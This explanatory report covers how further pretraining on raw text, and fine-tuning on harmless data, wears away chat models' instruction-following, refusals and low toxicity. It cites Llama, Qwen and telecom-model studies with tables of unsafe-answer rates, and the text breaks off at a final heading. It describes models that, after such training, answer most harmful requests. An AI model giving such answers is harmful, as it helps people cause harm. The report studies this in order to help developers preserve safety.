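# How further pretraining erodes instruction-following and safety behavior in chat models

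## What does it mean to pretrain a chat model further, and why is it done?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers build a chat model such as ChatGPT in two phases. They first train a network on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code to produce a *base model*. They then train the base model on example dialogues and on judgments of its answers. This second phase, *post-training*, produces a *chat model*, which follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

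*Continued pretraining* runs pretraining again on an existing model, usually with text that is new to it, such as Japanese web pages or last year's news. The model learns some of the new material, but a chat model also tends to lose part of what it learned in post-training.

### From base model to chat model

In pretraining, the model reads the opening of a document and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, write out the loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down. For one document it is

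L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and xᵢ for the i-th token. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. The formula has no term for usefulness or good manners. Predicting an abusive forum post lowers the loss just as well as predicting an encyclopedia.

A base model continues whatever text it is given. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *The RLHF Book*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A chat model answers Paris, but a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because questions often appear in lists.

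A chat model is trained in several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by two shorter rounds, the first on selected material such as math and code and the second on long documents. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. Next came direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes answers and a program checks them and rewards the correct ones. Older chat models, such as Meta's Llama 2, went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward reflects people's preferences. The order of post-training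 stages also varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released stages of Apertus 1.5, another open model, in which reinforcement learning comes before preference optimization.

The phases have also become slightly less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instruction data into the later part of base training, so a recent "base model" may already have seen a fair number of dialogues.

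Supervised fine-tuning uses nearly the same loss as pretraining. The difference is a mask:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ mᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's reply and 0 otherwise. The model still receives the user's question as input, but it isn't trained to predict it. Developers also tend to use a much lower learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. According to The RLHF Book, the peak learning rate for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. Even so, behavior changes quickly. In the book's practice exercise, a base model with a billion weights at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives short answers and stops.

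All these dialogues reach the model in a fixed format, the *chat template*, which uses special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. When somebody types a question into a chatbot, the software wraps the question in these markers and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A chat model is still a next-token predictor, so it replies by generating a likely continuation of this text.

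An invented news item shows how the two kinds of training treat the same fact.

| | Raw text | Templated dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | "The harbor bridge reopened on Tuesday after two years of repairs." | A marker that opens the user's turn; "When did the harbor bridge reopen?"; a marker that ends the turn; a marker that opens the assistant's turn; "It reopened on Tuesday."; a marker that ends the turn |
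| What counts toward the loss | Every token | The reply and the marker that ends it |

Continued pretraining uses only the middle column, which has no turn markers or requests, and so no replies that stop once they have met a request. A news archive also contains few examples of an assistant refusing to help with a crime.

### Reasons for training on raw text

In the research on this problem, the most common reason for further pretraining is to teach the model a new language. Most open models work best in English, and raw text in other languages is far easier to find than good dialogues. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. *Soro* (2026) describes a Tajik chatbot whose makers trained it on 1.9 billion tokens of text before any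 instruction tuning.

Developers also pretrain chat models further to adapt them to specialist fields. *ChronoLLM* (2025) drew its training data from a physics simulator's documentation, example scripts and user queries. Companies have similar material in their internal manuals.

Further pretraining can also add news of events that happened after a model's training text was collected. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) gathered about two million news articles from December 2023 to September 2024, a period they chose so that the articles would not be in the earlier training text of the models they tested.

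Sometimes teams start from the chat model because the base model, which looks like the natural place to add raw text, isn't public. Zhang, Mai and Flek, in *Effective Domain Adaptation of Instruction-Tuned LLMs for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks*, note that developers often keep base weights private because a model without post-training may be unsafe, and they cite Microsoft's Phi-4 as an example. Alibaba never released the base version of Qwen3 32B, so the Swallow team's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), a Japanese adaptation from two research institutes in Japan, had to start from the post-trained model at that size. OpenAI's gpt-oss has no public base version at any size, so *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026), from the same team, further pretrained the chat model on 400 billion tokens.

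The danger in all these cases is *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to lose old abilities, often abruptly, when it learns something new. Researchers drew attention to it in 1989, in very small networks. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, calls the forgetting of general abilities the main risk of continued pretraining. In a chat model, the chat behavior is also at risk. Li and Lee give one sample, a request in Chinese for information about Mexico City. The original model answered in English, with a tidy numbered list. After the Chinese training, it answered in Chinese, in three sentences that all ended with the same remark about a historic city with rich cultural resources. One sample proves little, but it shows how a model can gain a new language while getting worse at answering.

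### Three routes to an updated chat model

Suppose a team has a collection of Japanese text and wants a chat model that is good at Japanese. The cheapest plan is to train an existing chat model directly on the text and hope that it keeps its instruction-following and safety behavior.

A more cautious team trains the base model on the text and then repeats post-training. This is expensive, and outsiders can rarely repeat what the developer did. Jindal and colleagues cite 10 million hand-annotated examples for the chat version of Llama 3, and they note that the instruction data behind Llama and Qwen is not public. Other teams use their own, smaller datasets. The Tajik model used 40,000 examples, and Huang and colleagues used about 80,000 for their Traditional Chinese work, most of them written by GPT-4. Computing time adds to the expense. Post-training took roughly nine of the 56 days that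 Ettinger and colleagues needed for their largest model, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors.

The remaining route also trains the base model on the text, but replaces post-training with arithmetic. The *chat vector* τ is the difference between two sets of weights, which the team adds to the newly trained base model:

τ = θ_chat − θ_base

θ_new = θ_continued + τ

Here θ_continued stands for the base model's weights after continued pretraining. The sum is computed weight by weight and involves no training. It requires both the base and chat versions of the original model, so it can't be used with Phi-4 or gpt-oss.

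Real projects mix these routes, which makes their results harder to interpret. The Swallow team built its Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion weights from base versions, and its 32-billion model from the chat version. It trained all three on 200 billion tokens of "pretraining" text that already included dialogues and worked reasoning, then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 32-billion model's good scores are therefore not evidence that chat behavior survives training on raw text. QwQ Bakeneko, another Japanese model in the Swallow team's comparison, is a cleaner case of the arithmetic route. Its developers trained a Qwen2.5 base model on 18 billion more tokens, then added the chat vector of QwQ, a reasoning model from the same family.

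### How researchers measure the behavior

The usual test of instruction-following is IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes its 541 prompts, which contain 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a length of 450 to 500 words, no commas, or an answer in a given data format. Under strict scoring, the program checks the reply as it stands. An email that should end with "P.S. I do like the cake" fails if the model puts that line in bold, which seems harsh. Loose scoring also tries the reply without its bold formatting, its first line or its last line, and counts the instruction as followed if any version passes. But this can pass replies that should fail, such as an overlong answer that meets the limit only because the program removed a line.

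Either kind of scoring can count single instructions or whole prompts, and a prompt passes only if the reply meets every instruction. That makes four IFEval scores, which can differ widely. Jindal and colleagues measured the chat version of Llama 3 8B at 35% on the hardest of the four and 53% on the easiest. Results from different papers are comparable only if they use the same score.

A deeper problem with IFEval is that developers now train for it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced 58 new types of checkable instruction. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on the new set. Ettinger and colleagues still report a gap for the later Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which scored 93.8% on IFEval and 68.1% on the new set. So when continued pretraining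 lowers an IFEval score, some of the loss may be in practised skill at IFEval's 25 instruction types rather than in general instruction-following.

No program can check replies to open questions, so researchers ask a stronger model to grade them. Huang and colleagues used 80 questions and had GPT-4 give each answer up to 10 points for qualities such as relevance and correctness, with GPT-4's own answers as the standard for a 10. This method is quick, but the scores reflect the grader's preferences. Huang and colleagues also ran a language detector, since a fluent answer in the wrong language is still a failure. Li and Lee added a count of repeated word sequences, which detects the fault in the Mexico City reply.

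Safety requires separate tests, and Huang and colleagues used two. For toxicity, they gave their models about 2,200 sentence openings, more than half of them chosen as especially likely to draw out toxic text. They scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier, a program that rates text for insults, threats and similar content, and counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the *unsafe-answer rate*, they gave every model 200 prompts in each of seven areas, including crime and privacy, and had GPT-3.5 judge the replies. The two tests measure different things, since a polite explanation of how to commit fraud is unsafe but may still get a low toxicity score.

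A low unsafe-answer rate can also be misleading. A model that refuses every request would score zero, and one that produces only babble might do nearly as well. The remedy is to also count *false refusals*, or how often a model declines a harmless question, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

Raw drops in score are hard to compare across models, because some models gained much more from post-training than others. A more telling figure is the *share of the gain lost*:

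share lost = (chat score − score after continued pretraining) / (chat score − base score)

Suppose a base model scores 20 on a test, its chat version scores 60, and the chat version scores 50 after continued pretraining. Continued pretraining removed 10 of the 40 points that post-training had added, so the share lost is 25%. If the score had fallen to 20, the share lost would be 100%, and the model would do no better on the test than the base model. The formula also works for toxicity, where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

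Expressing the loss as a share of the gain from chat training is misleading when that gain was small. On the strictest IFEval score, Jindal and colleagues found 9.1% for the Llama 3 8B base model and 35.3% for its chat version, a gain of 26 points. For Qwen 2 with 1.5 billion weights, the scores were 14.1% and 15.7%, a gain of only 1.6 points. A one-point drop in that model's score would be a loss of about 60%, but only five or six of the 541 prompts.

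## How much instruction-following is lost, and how fast?

Training on a billion tokens of ordinary news text can remove about half of the instruction-following that a chat model gained in post-training. Jindal and colleagues at Samsung Research found this by measuring one chat model after three amounts of new text. Some of the loss was in the model's habit of giving answers in the requested format, rather than in its ability to find them.

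### A billion tokens of news

The Samsung team trained the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B on sets of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens of news. The articles averaged 650 tokens, so the smallest set held about 150,000 articles and the largest about 1.5 million. The team packed several articles into each training sequence but blocked attention between them so that the model couldn't use one article as context for another.

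Even the largest set was tiny by pretraining standards. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B was originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 15,000 times as much, according to *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

The table gives the strictest of the four IFEval scores, in percent.

| New tokens | Chat model | Share of the gain lost | Base model | Base model plus chat vector |
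|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.30 | – | 9.06 | – |
| 100 million | 29.21 | 23% | 8.69 | 37.52 |
| 500 million | 26.80 | 32% | 9.61 | 36.78 |
| 1 billion | 22.55 | 49% | 9.80 | 37.52 |

After 1 billion tokens of news training, the chat model had lost 49% of its lead over the original base model on the strictest IFEval score, calculated as (35.30 − 22.55) / (35.30 − 9.06). The chat model passed 191 of the 541 prompts before the training and 122 afterward, while the base model passed 49. On the three more forgiving IFEval scores, the loss was between 36% and 43%.

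The paper's prose understates these drops, giving a maximum of 5.7 points after 100 million tokens and 10 points after 1 billion. The results table contains drops of up to 7.7 and 13.7 points. Ishan Jindal's 2025 blog post, *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost*, repeats the 10-point figure. The table is the better source because it lists every score.

The loss begins quickly. The chat model's score fell 6.1 points over the first 100 million tokens, 2.4 over the next 400 million, and 4.3 over the last 500 million. The exact shape of this curve is uncertain, because with 541 prompts chance alone can easily shift a score near 30% by two points. The total drop of nearly 13 points is much too large to be due to chance. The decline also shows no sign of leveling off. At the pace of the last 500 million tokens, the rest of the gain would be gone after another 1.6 billion, and some projects train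 on far more than that. The Swallow team's Japanese version of gpt-oss, for example, was trained on 400 billion.

Other projects may see a faster or slower loss, because a higher learning rate changes the weights more for the same amount of text. Jindal and colleagues don't report their learning rate. Öncel and colleagues found that, in base models, the best learning rate for absorbing new facts differed by roughly a factor of ten from the best one for keeping general abilities. It is also unclear how many times the Samsung model was trained on each article. The team's cost estimate assumed five passes over the 100 million tokens. If the real runs did the same, the smallest one used 500 million tokens of training.

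### Wrong answers or the wrong format?

A model can fail an IFEval prompt because it has become less capable or because it has merely stopped presenting its work as instructed, and the failure doesn't show which. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, makes the two easier to distinguish because Jindal and colleagues scored it in two ways. They don't define their labels, "EM" (for exact match) and "strict-EM", but these almost certainly refer to the two standard settings of the test software they used, EleutherAI's evaluation harness. Both settings require the right number, but the strict one accepts it only after four hash signs (####), while the lenient one takes the last number anywhere in the reply. The prompt included five solved problems, which gave the model examples of the hash-sign format to copy.

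| Model | Strict GSM8K | Lenient GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 74.98 | 75.06 |
| Chat model after 1 billion tokens | 55.42 | 68.01 |
| Base model | 49.20 | 49.58 |
| Base model after 1 billion tokens | 39.04 | 47.08 |
| Base model after 1 billion tokens, plus chat vector | 49.51 | 73.16 |

Before it was trained on news, the chat model put almost every right answer in the right place. Afterward, its strict score was 19.6 points lower and its lenient score was 7.1 points lower. So roughly a third of the strict loss came from wrong answers, and the rest came from right answers that the strict scoring program couldn't find.

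Eroded post-training can't explain all of the format loss, because the base model, which had no post-training, also became worse at the format. Its strict score fell by 10 points, while its lenient score fell by only 2.5. The strict score had been even lower, at 34.04, after 100 million tokens. News training seems to weaken a more general tendency to continue in the format of the examples in the prompt.

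A fairer measure of the damage to post-training compares the chat model with a base model trained on the same news. On strict GSM8K, the chat model's lead shrank from 25.8 points to 16.4, a loss of 36%. The simple formula, which uses the original base model, would give 76%. On IFEval, the fairer measure gives 51% and the simple formula 49%, because the base model's score barely changed.

The chat model's knowledge held up much better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, its score rose from 63.8% to 65.5%. Its average on four multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science changed by no more than a quarter of a point. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its score fell from 39.7% to 35.5%, close to the original base model's 34.5%. This is probably because MMLU-Pro, like GSM8K, requires the model to write out an answer, which the software then looks for in the text.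 In the other multiple-choice tests, the software only compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options.

Supervised fine-tuning can produce a similar split. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports relatively large drops on IFEval and attributes part of them to shorter replies. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average IFEval reply from Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model shrank from 1,721 characters to 572. A model that writes so little will fail most prompts that require several hundred words, regardless of how much knowledge it retains.

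The Samsung paper doesn't report reply lengths, so it's unclear whether the same thing happened there. Stray formatting, which would be a harmless cause, probably doesn't explain the drop in its IFEval scores. The loose score for whole prompts, which overlooks such formatting, fell from 41.77 to 28.10, slightly more than the strict score did.

### The same news in the base model

The last column of the IFEval table shows the arithmetic route, in which Jindal and colleagues trained the base model on the news and then added Llama 3's original chat vector. After 1 billion tokens, this model scored 37.52 on IFEval, 15 points above the chat model trained on the same articles. It also scored slightly above the original chat model, though that difference is within the range of chance. On MMLU it reached 67.5%, two points more than the chat model trained on the news. So the news text was compatible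 with good instruction-following, and the damage came from training the chat model directly on it.

Strict GSM8K is the exception. The combined model solved almost as many problems as the original chat model, with a lenient score of 73.16, but its strict score was only 49.51 because about a third of its correct answers were in the wrong place. Adding the chat vector can't be the only cause, since adding it to the *original* base model gives back the original chat model, which didn't have this problem. The news training must have contributed, and the chat vector didn't undo its effect. A person reading the replies might not mind, but a program that requires the number in a fixed position would reject many correct answers.

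*Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*, the 2025 workshop version of the paper, presents the chat vector as a lightweight substitute for repeating instruction tuning. The original experiment did not test this directly, because none of its models went through ordinary instruction tuning after training on the news. Öncel and colleagues did use that order, training Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B on new web text before applying supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization with a public dataset. The new knowledge survived the supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization then reduced it in Llama but increased it in OLMo2.

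The Samsung team also didn't ask its models any questions about the news, so its scores measure what the models lost through the training but not what they learned.

### A reasoning model and company documents

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports both how much a chat model learned from further training and how much instruction-following it lost. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on those documents alone. Qwen3-8B was a chat model that had learned instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning partly through reinforcement learning. After the new training, its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, while its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 85% to 45%.

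The share of the gain lost depends on the score of the Qwen3-8B base model. If the base model had scored zero, the share would be 40 of 85 points, or 47%, which is the minimum. With a base score of 30%, it would be 40 of 55 points, or 73%.

Qwen3's more elaborate post-training and much higher starting score did not protect it from a large drop. The size of the drop also makes it hard to dismiss the Samsung result as a quirk of an older model that followed instructions rather poorly to begin with. It doesn't show that Qwen3 is more fragile than Llama 3, since the text and probably the training settings differed.

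### Why some studies find little forgetting

Other recent work on continued pretraining seems far more reassuring. Öncel and colleagues trained six base models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on 6 or 40 billion tokens of web text crawled after the models' original training. Average accuracy on 13 general tests changed by no more than one percentage point in any model, and five of the six even improved on questions about older news. The researchers attribute this to the many old pages in a new web crawl. Only 30 to 40% of the addresses in their data were new, so the models were also trained again on familiar material.

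This fits the Samsung results better than it first appears to. Öncel and colleagues studied base models, and the Samsung base model hardly changed on IFEval either. Öncel and colleagues also did not include IFEval in their 13 tests. The Samsung experiment used five of those tests, and the chat model finished no more than about two points below its starting score on each. A team relying on such tests would have seen almost no sign that the chat model had lost half of its IFEval gain.

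Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after some further stage of training. They found low to moderate forgetting from pretraining on a specialist field. Their measure is stricter than a change in average accuracy, because new correct answers can't make up for lost ones. They count the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly after it, then subtract the number that guessing would produce:

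forgetting = (share of questions that went from right to wrong) − (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

Here a and b are the accuracies before and after the training, and k is the number of options per question. If a model scores 70% both times on a test with four options, the correction is 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 3% of the questions.

Only five of the model pairs involve continued pretraining, while most involve instruction tuning or training on worked reasoning. In all five, a general Qwen2.5 base model became a specialized base model for code or math. The four code models forgot between 6.4% and 8.0% of the questions, which Harmon and colleagues class as low. The math model forgot 12.9%, which they class as moderate, and it forgot the most in the liberal arts subject group, at 20%.

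Ordinary instruction tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model led to 8.2% forgetting, slightly more than the 7.6% for the code model of the same size. The code model also gained new correct answers on 6.2% of the questions, so most of the change would not show up in its average accuracy.

None of these five pairs started from a chat model, so there was no post-training to erode. The tests also suited base models, because they were multiple-choice questions and the prompts included a few solved examples to show the answer format.

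In the 2026 conference version of the study, Harmon and colleagues gave the same models chat-style prompts without those examples, and forgetting looked much larger. Asked about a US president, a code model might answer and then continue with program code, often with further answers within it. Harmon and colleagues treat this as a distortion, which is reasonable for a study of what models still *know*, but it is much of the problem for anyone who wants a usable assistant. They noticed similar behavior in chat models trained further on code reasoning, some of which gave a number when the prompt required the letter of an option.

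In the same study, the code model with 3 billion weights lost 13% of its original model's actual knowledge, while the one with 32 billion lost 9%. Larger chat models may likewise keep more of their instruction-following, but the Samsung and Thinking Machines measurements don't test this, because both come from models with about 8 billion weights.

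## What happens to refusals, toxicity and other safety behavior?

Li and Lee (2024) found that further pretraining on a billion tokens of Chinese text made Llama 2's chat model much more likely to give toxic replies to Chinese prompts, but only slightly more likely to give them to English prompts. Theirs is one of the few studies that test a chat model's safety before and after training on raw text. They didn't test refusals. The evidence on refusals comes mostly from fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers, a different kind of training that has weakened refusals in many chat models.

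### A billion tokens of Chinese

Li and Lee trained Llama-2-7b-chat at a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, then compared it with the original chat model and with the Llama 2 base model.

| Measure | Prompts | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after training | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies (%) | English | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| | Chinese | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 | 22% |
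| Truthfulness (%) | English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 79% |
| | Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 32% |
| Sentiment | English | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 56% |
| | Chinese | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 76% |
| Repetition | English | 0.843 | 0.080 | 0.137 | 7% |
| | Chinese | 0.796 | 0.103 | 0.552 | 65% |

The toxicity prompts came from ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about minority groups, and ToxiGen's own classifier judged the replies. With Chinese prompts, the chat model lost (5.74 − 0.22) / (24.80 − 0.22), or 22%, of the improvement from post-training. It lost only about 0.1% with English prompts, so a team that tested only in English would have missed the problem. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adapts models to less common languages, warns that English-centered safety tests can overlook problems like this.

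Safety behavior may have weakened in English too. The English toxicity score was so close to zero that a moderate weakening might not show, and the other English scores all got worse. Truthfulness fell more in English than in Chinese. It was measured with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The score is the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers in a list of true and false ones. However, post-training had added only 5.6 points to this score in English and 3.8 in Chinese, so both percentages are based on small differences.

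The sentiment score rates how positive the tone is in text about various groups of people. The drop shows that the model was moving back toward the base model, but a more neutral tone poses little danger.

Repetition is a fault that any user would notice. Li and Lee counted sequences of four tokens in the prompt and reply together:

rep-4 = 1 − (number of different sequences) / (number of all sequences)

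More than half of the sequences (0.552) were repeats. The base model repeated itself even more, so the chat model was again reverting toward the base model's behavior.

The model's knowledge hardly changed. Its score rose from 46.6% to 49.1% on MMLU and from 32.9% to 33.4% on a Chinese exam, and it fell by 1.6 points or less on two English tests of science and common sense. (The paper's text says that almost all the further-trained models beat the original on those two English tests, but its results table shows that almost none did.)

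Part of the rise in toxicity may come from the model answering in Chinese more often. In a separate test, the original chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, which was probably the language of most of its safety training. After the Chinese training, it answered 84% of them in Chinese. Post-training still had some effect in Chinese, since the base model answered in Chinese about as often (79%) but its replies were toxic more than four times as often. Safety training also carried over between languages in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), where training in some languages improved safety almost as much in languages absent from the training set. Li and Lee's Chinese scores are less certain than their English ones because the toxicity classifier comes from an English benchmark.

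### Training fewer of the weights

Li and Lee then tried to limit the damage by changing less of the model. They froze its first ten or last ten layers so that training couldn't alter them. In other runs, they froze either the attention modules in every layer, which bring in information from other tokens, or the feed-forward modules, which process each token separately. They also tried training only one of these module types and freezing everything else in the layers.

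Li and Lee's remaining runs used adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of new ones. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to some of the model's weight matrices. (IA)³ is more restrictive, since it only scales some of the model's internal signals up or down. They ran each method at the original learning rate and at ten times that rate.

The table lists the trained models by how often they answered Chinese prompts in Chinese. The other figures are also for Chinese.

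| Model | Replies in Chinese (%) | Repetition | Toxic replies (%) | Chinese exam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.95 | 0.103 | 0.22 | 32.9 |
| (IA)³ | 1.10 | 0.109 | 0.17 | 32.6 |
| (IA)³, higher rate | 4.05 | 0.143 | 0.11 | 31.8 |
| LoRA | 28.85 | 0.244 | 0.79 | 33.8 |
| Attention frozen | 58.50 | 0.401 | 3.15 | 32.2 |
| Only feed-forward trained | 58.60 | 0.409 | 3.39 | 33.4 |
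| Only attention trained | 61.95 | 0.441 | 3.27 | 33.3 |
| Feed-forward frozen | 63.80 | 0.443 | 3.31 | 32.6 |
| Last ten layers frozen | 76.25 | 0.524 | 4.69 | 33.5 |
| Nothing frozen | 83.50 | 0.552 | 5.74 | 33.4 |
| First ten layers frozen | 89.20 | 0.599 | 7.12 | 31.9 |
| LoRA, higher rate | 90.85 | 0.621 | 7.97 | 33.0 |

Repetition rises at every step down the list of trained models, and toxicity rises at nearly every step. The (IA)³ models kept both low because they barely changed, and they still answered nearly everything in English. Every model that answered mostly in Chinese was toxic at least 14 times as often as the original. LoRA at the lower rate looks like the best compromise, but it still answered most Chinese prompts in English and repeated itself more than twice as much as the original.

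The learning rate mattered more than which part of the network Li and Lee trained. LoRA at the higher rate produced the most toxic and repetitive model, even though it trained few weights and left all the original ones unchanged.

The change of language probably explains only part of the toxicity. Of the two LoRA runs, the one at the higher rate had about three times the share of replies in Chinese but ten times the toxicity, so the Chinese replies themselves had probably become more toxic. The comparison is rough because the language test used sentences from TED talks instead of the toxicity prompts.

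It is also unclear what benefit came with the toxicity. The toxic models answered in Chinese more often, but they didn't show more knowledge on the Chinese exam, where all eleven trained models scored between 31.8% and 33.8%. The gentler LoRA run scored highest.

### From toxicity to refusals

A toxicity score doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, since a polite reply can still be harmful. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that a Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 77% of requests in widely used languages and 80% in less common ones. In Li and Lee's tests, the Llama 2 base model was toxic only 20 to 25% of the time, but the prompts were different, so one figure can't be converted into the other. A chat model that is toxic in 5.74% of its replies might refuse most harmful requests or only a few.

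A chat model that drifts back toward its base model may still refuse harmful requests, because some recent base models already do. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) found that a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests, a Llama base model 47.5% and a Ministral base model 29.5%. Llama 2, from 2023, may therefore be a poor guide to newer models.

Refusal rates for a chat model before and after training on raw text alone are hard to find. Huang and colleagues counted unsafe answers, but they did so to test the chat vector. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) ran the closest newer experiment in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. As a baseline for their own method, they trained chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 500 million tokens of web text in each of seven languages, including Amharic and Tamil. They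 updated only the first two and last two layers and the weights that convert tokens to and from the model's internal representation.

Instruction-following still got much worse. Averaged over the seven languages, the strict IFEval score in English fell from 70% to 37% for Qwen2.5 and from 73% to 30% for Llama 3.1. But two safety scores in the new languages rose. For Qwen2.5, the average ToxiGen score, where higher is safer, went from about 9% to 14%. In a later test of Qwen3 14B in three of the languages, scores rose in Amharic and fell slightly in Bengali and Telugu.

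This result conflicts with Li and Lee less than it seems to. The test didn't have models write replies. It measured how likely they were to produce harmless sentences rather than harmful ones, and a model might improve on that just by getting better at Amharic. The truthfulness scores suggest that such measures can be unreliable in these languages. After training, Llama 3.1 scored 0% in Amharic and Tamil and 94% in Sinhala, while the original chat model had scored between 15% and 46% in all seven languages. The same kind of training is unlikely to have made the model so much less truthful in Tamil and so much more truthful in Sinhala.

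*SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) examined public versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B whose developers had further pretrained them on telecom standards and research papers, though it may not provide the missing refusal test. On DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, the telecom models gave unsafe answers 78.2% and 77.7% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 6.8% for the ordinary chat versions.

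However, the paper describes this kind of training as starting from a *base* model. The developers then used a dataset with no explicit safety examples to teach the models to chat. If so, the telecom models never had safety training to lose. Djuhera and colleagues also suggest that technical text can bring out harmful behavior, but they didn't include the comparison needed to test that, a base model with the same instruction tuning but no telecom text.

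The result is still a warning for teams that train a base model on new text and then run their own post-training. If their examples teach only helpfulness, the model may help with nearly anything. In this case, another round of instruction tuning with only 2,500 safety examples mixed in reduced the Llama model's rate from 78.2% to 15.5%.

### Harmless fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that refusals are fragile comes from fine-tuning finished chat models on harmless data. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, credit Qi and colleagues (2023) with showing that even benign examples can shift a model toward harmful output. Later studies repeated the finding on newer models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned models on Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and replies,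 and Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned models on telecom questions and answers.

All of these studies used instruction data, not raw text, and usually only a few thousand short examples. The results show that refusals can weaken without any harmful training data, but they aren't enough to estimate how many refusals a model would lose from training on a billion tokens of news.

| Study | Chat model | Harmless examples | Unsafe answers before (%) | Unsafe answers after (%) |
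|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | about 480,000, telecom | 5.0 | 36.7 |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | about 480,000, telecom | 11.3 | 27.0 |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 64, telecom | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| Bach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 3,000, general | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| Bach and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 3,000, general | 2.1 | 12.7 |

The two teams used different harmful requests, which is why the same Llama 3.1 model has two starting rates.

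Training Llama 3.1 on 64 telecom questions, each seen five times, raised its rate by about six points. A telecom dataset one hundred times larger raised it by seven. The largest dataset did more damage, especially to Llama 2, but the amount of data is not the only thing that matters.

Bach and colleagues looked for the examples that did the most harm by computing the size of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly that example alone would change the model's weights. They trained Llama 3.1 on 3,000 examples at a time. The examples with the largest gradients raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3.2% to 15.1%, while those near the median raised it only to 4.9%. The large-gradient examples also moved the model's predictions closer to those of the base model. Many of these examples had very short answers, where the chat model would have written at length.

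*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that reformatting the answers in a harmless dataset could make a model trained on it either safer or less safe, so the form of a harmless answer can matter as well as its content.

The problem occurs across different subjects. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found weaker refusals after ordinary fine-tuning on math, medical questions and general instructions. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that the losses compound when developers adapt a model to several fields in turn. But the outcome depends on how the model first acquired its safety behavior. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), models trained on safety data during pretraining became only marginally less safe after fine-tuning on math problems, while the safety of other models dropped much more.

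### Safety training first or last

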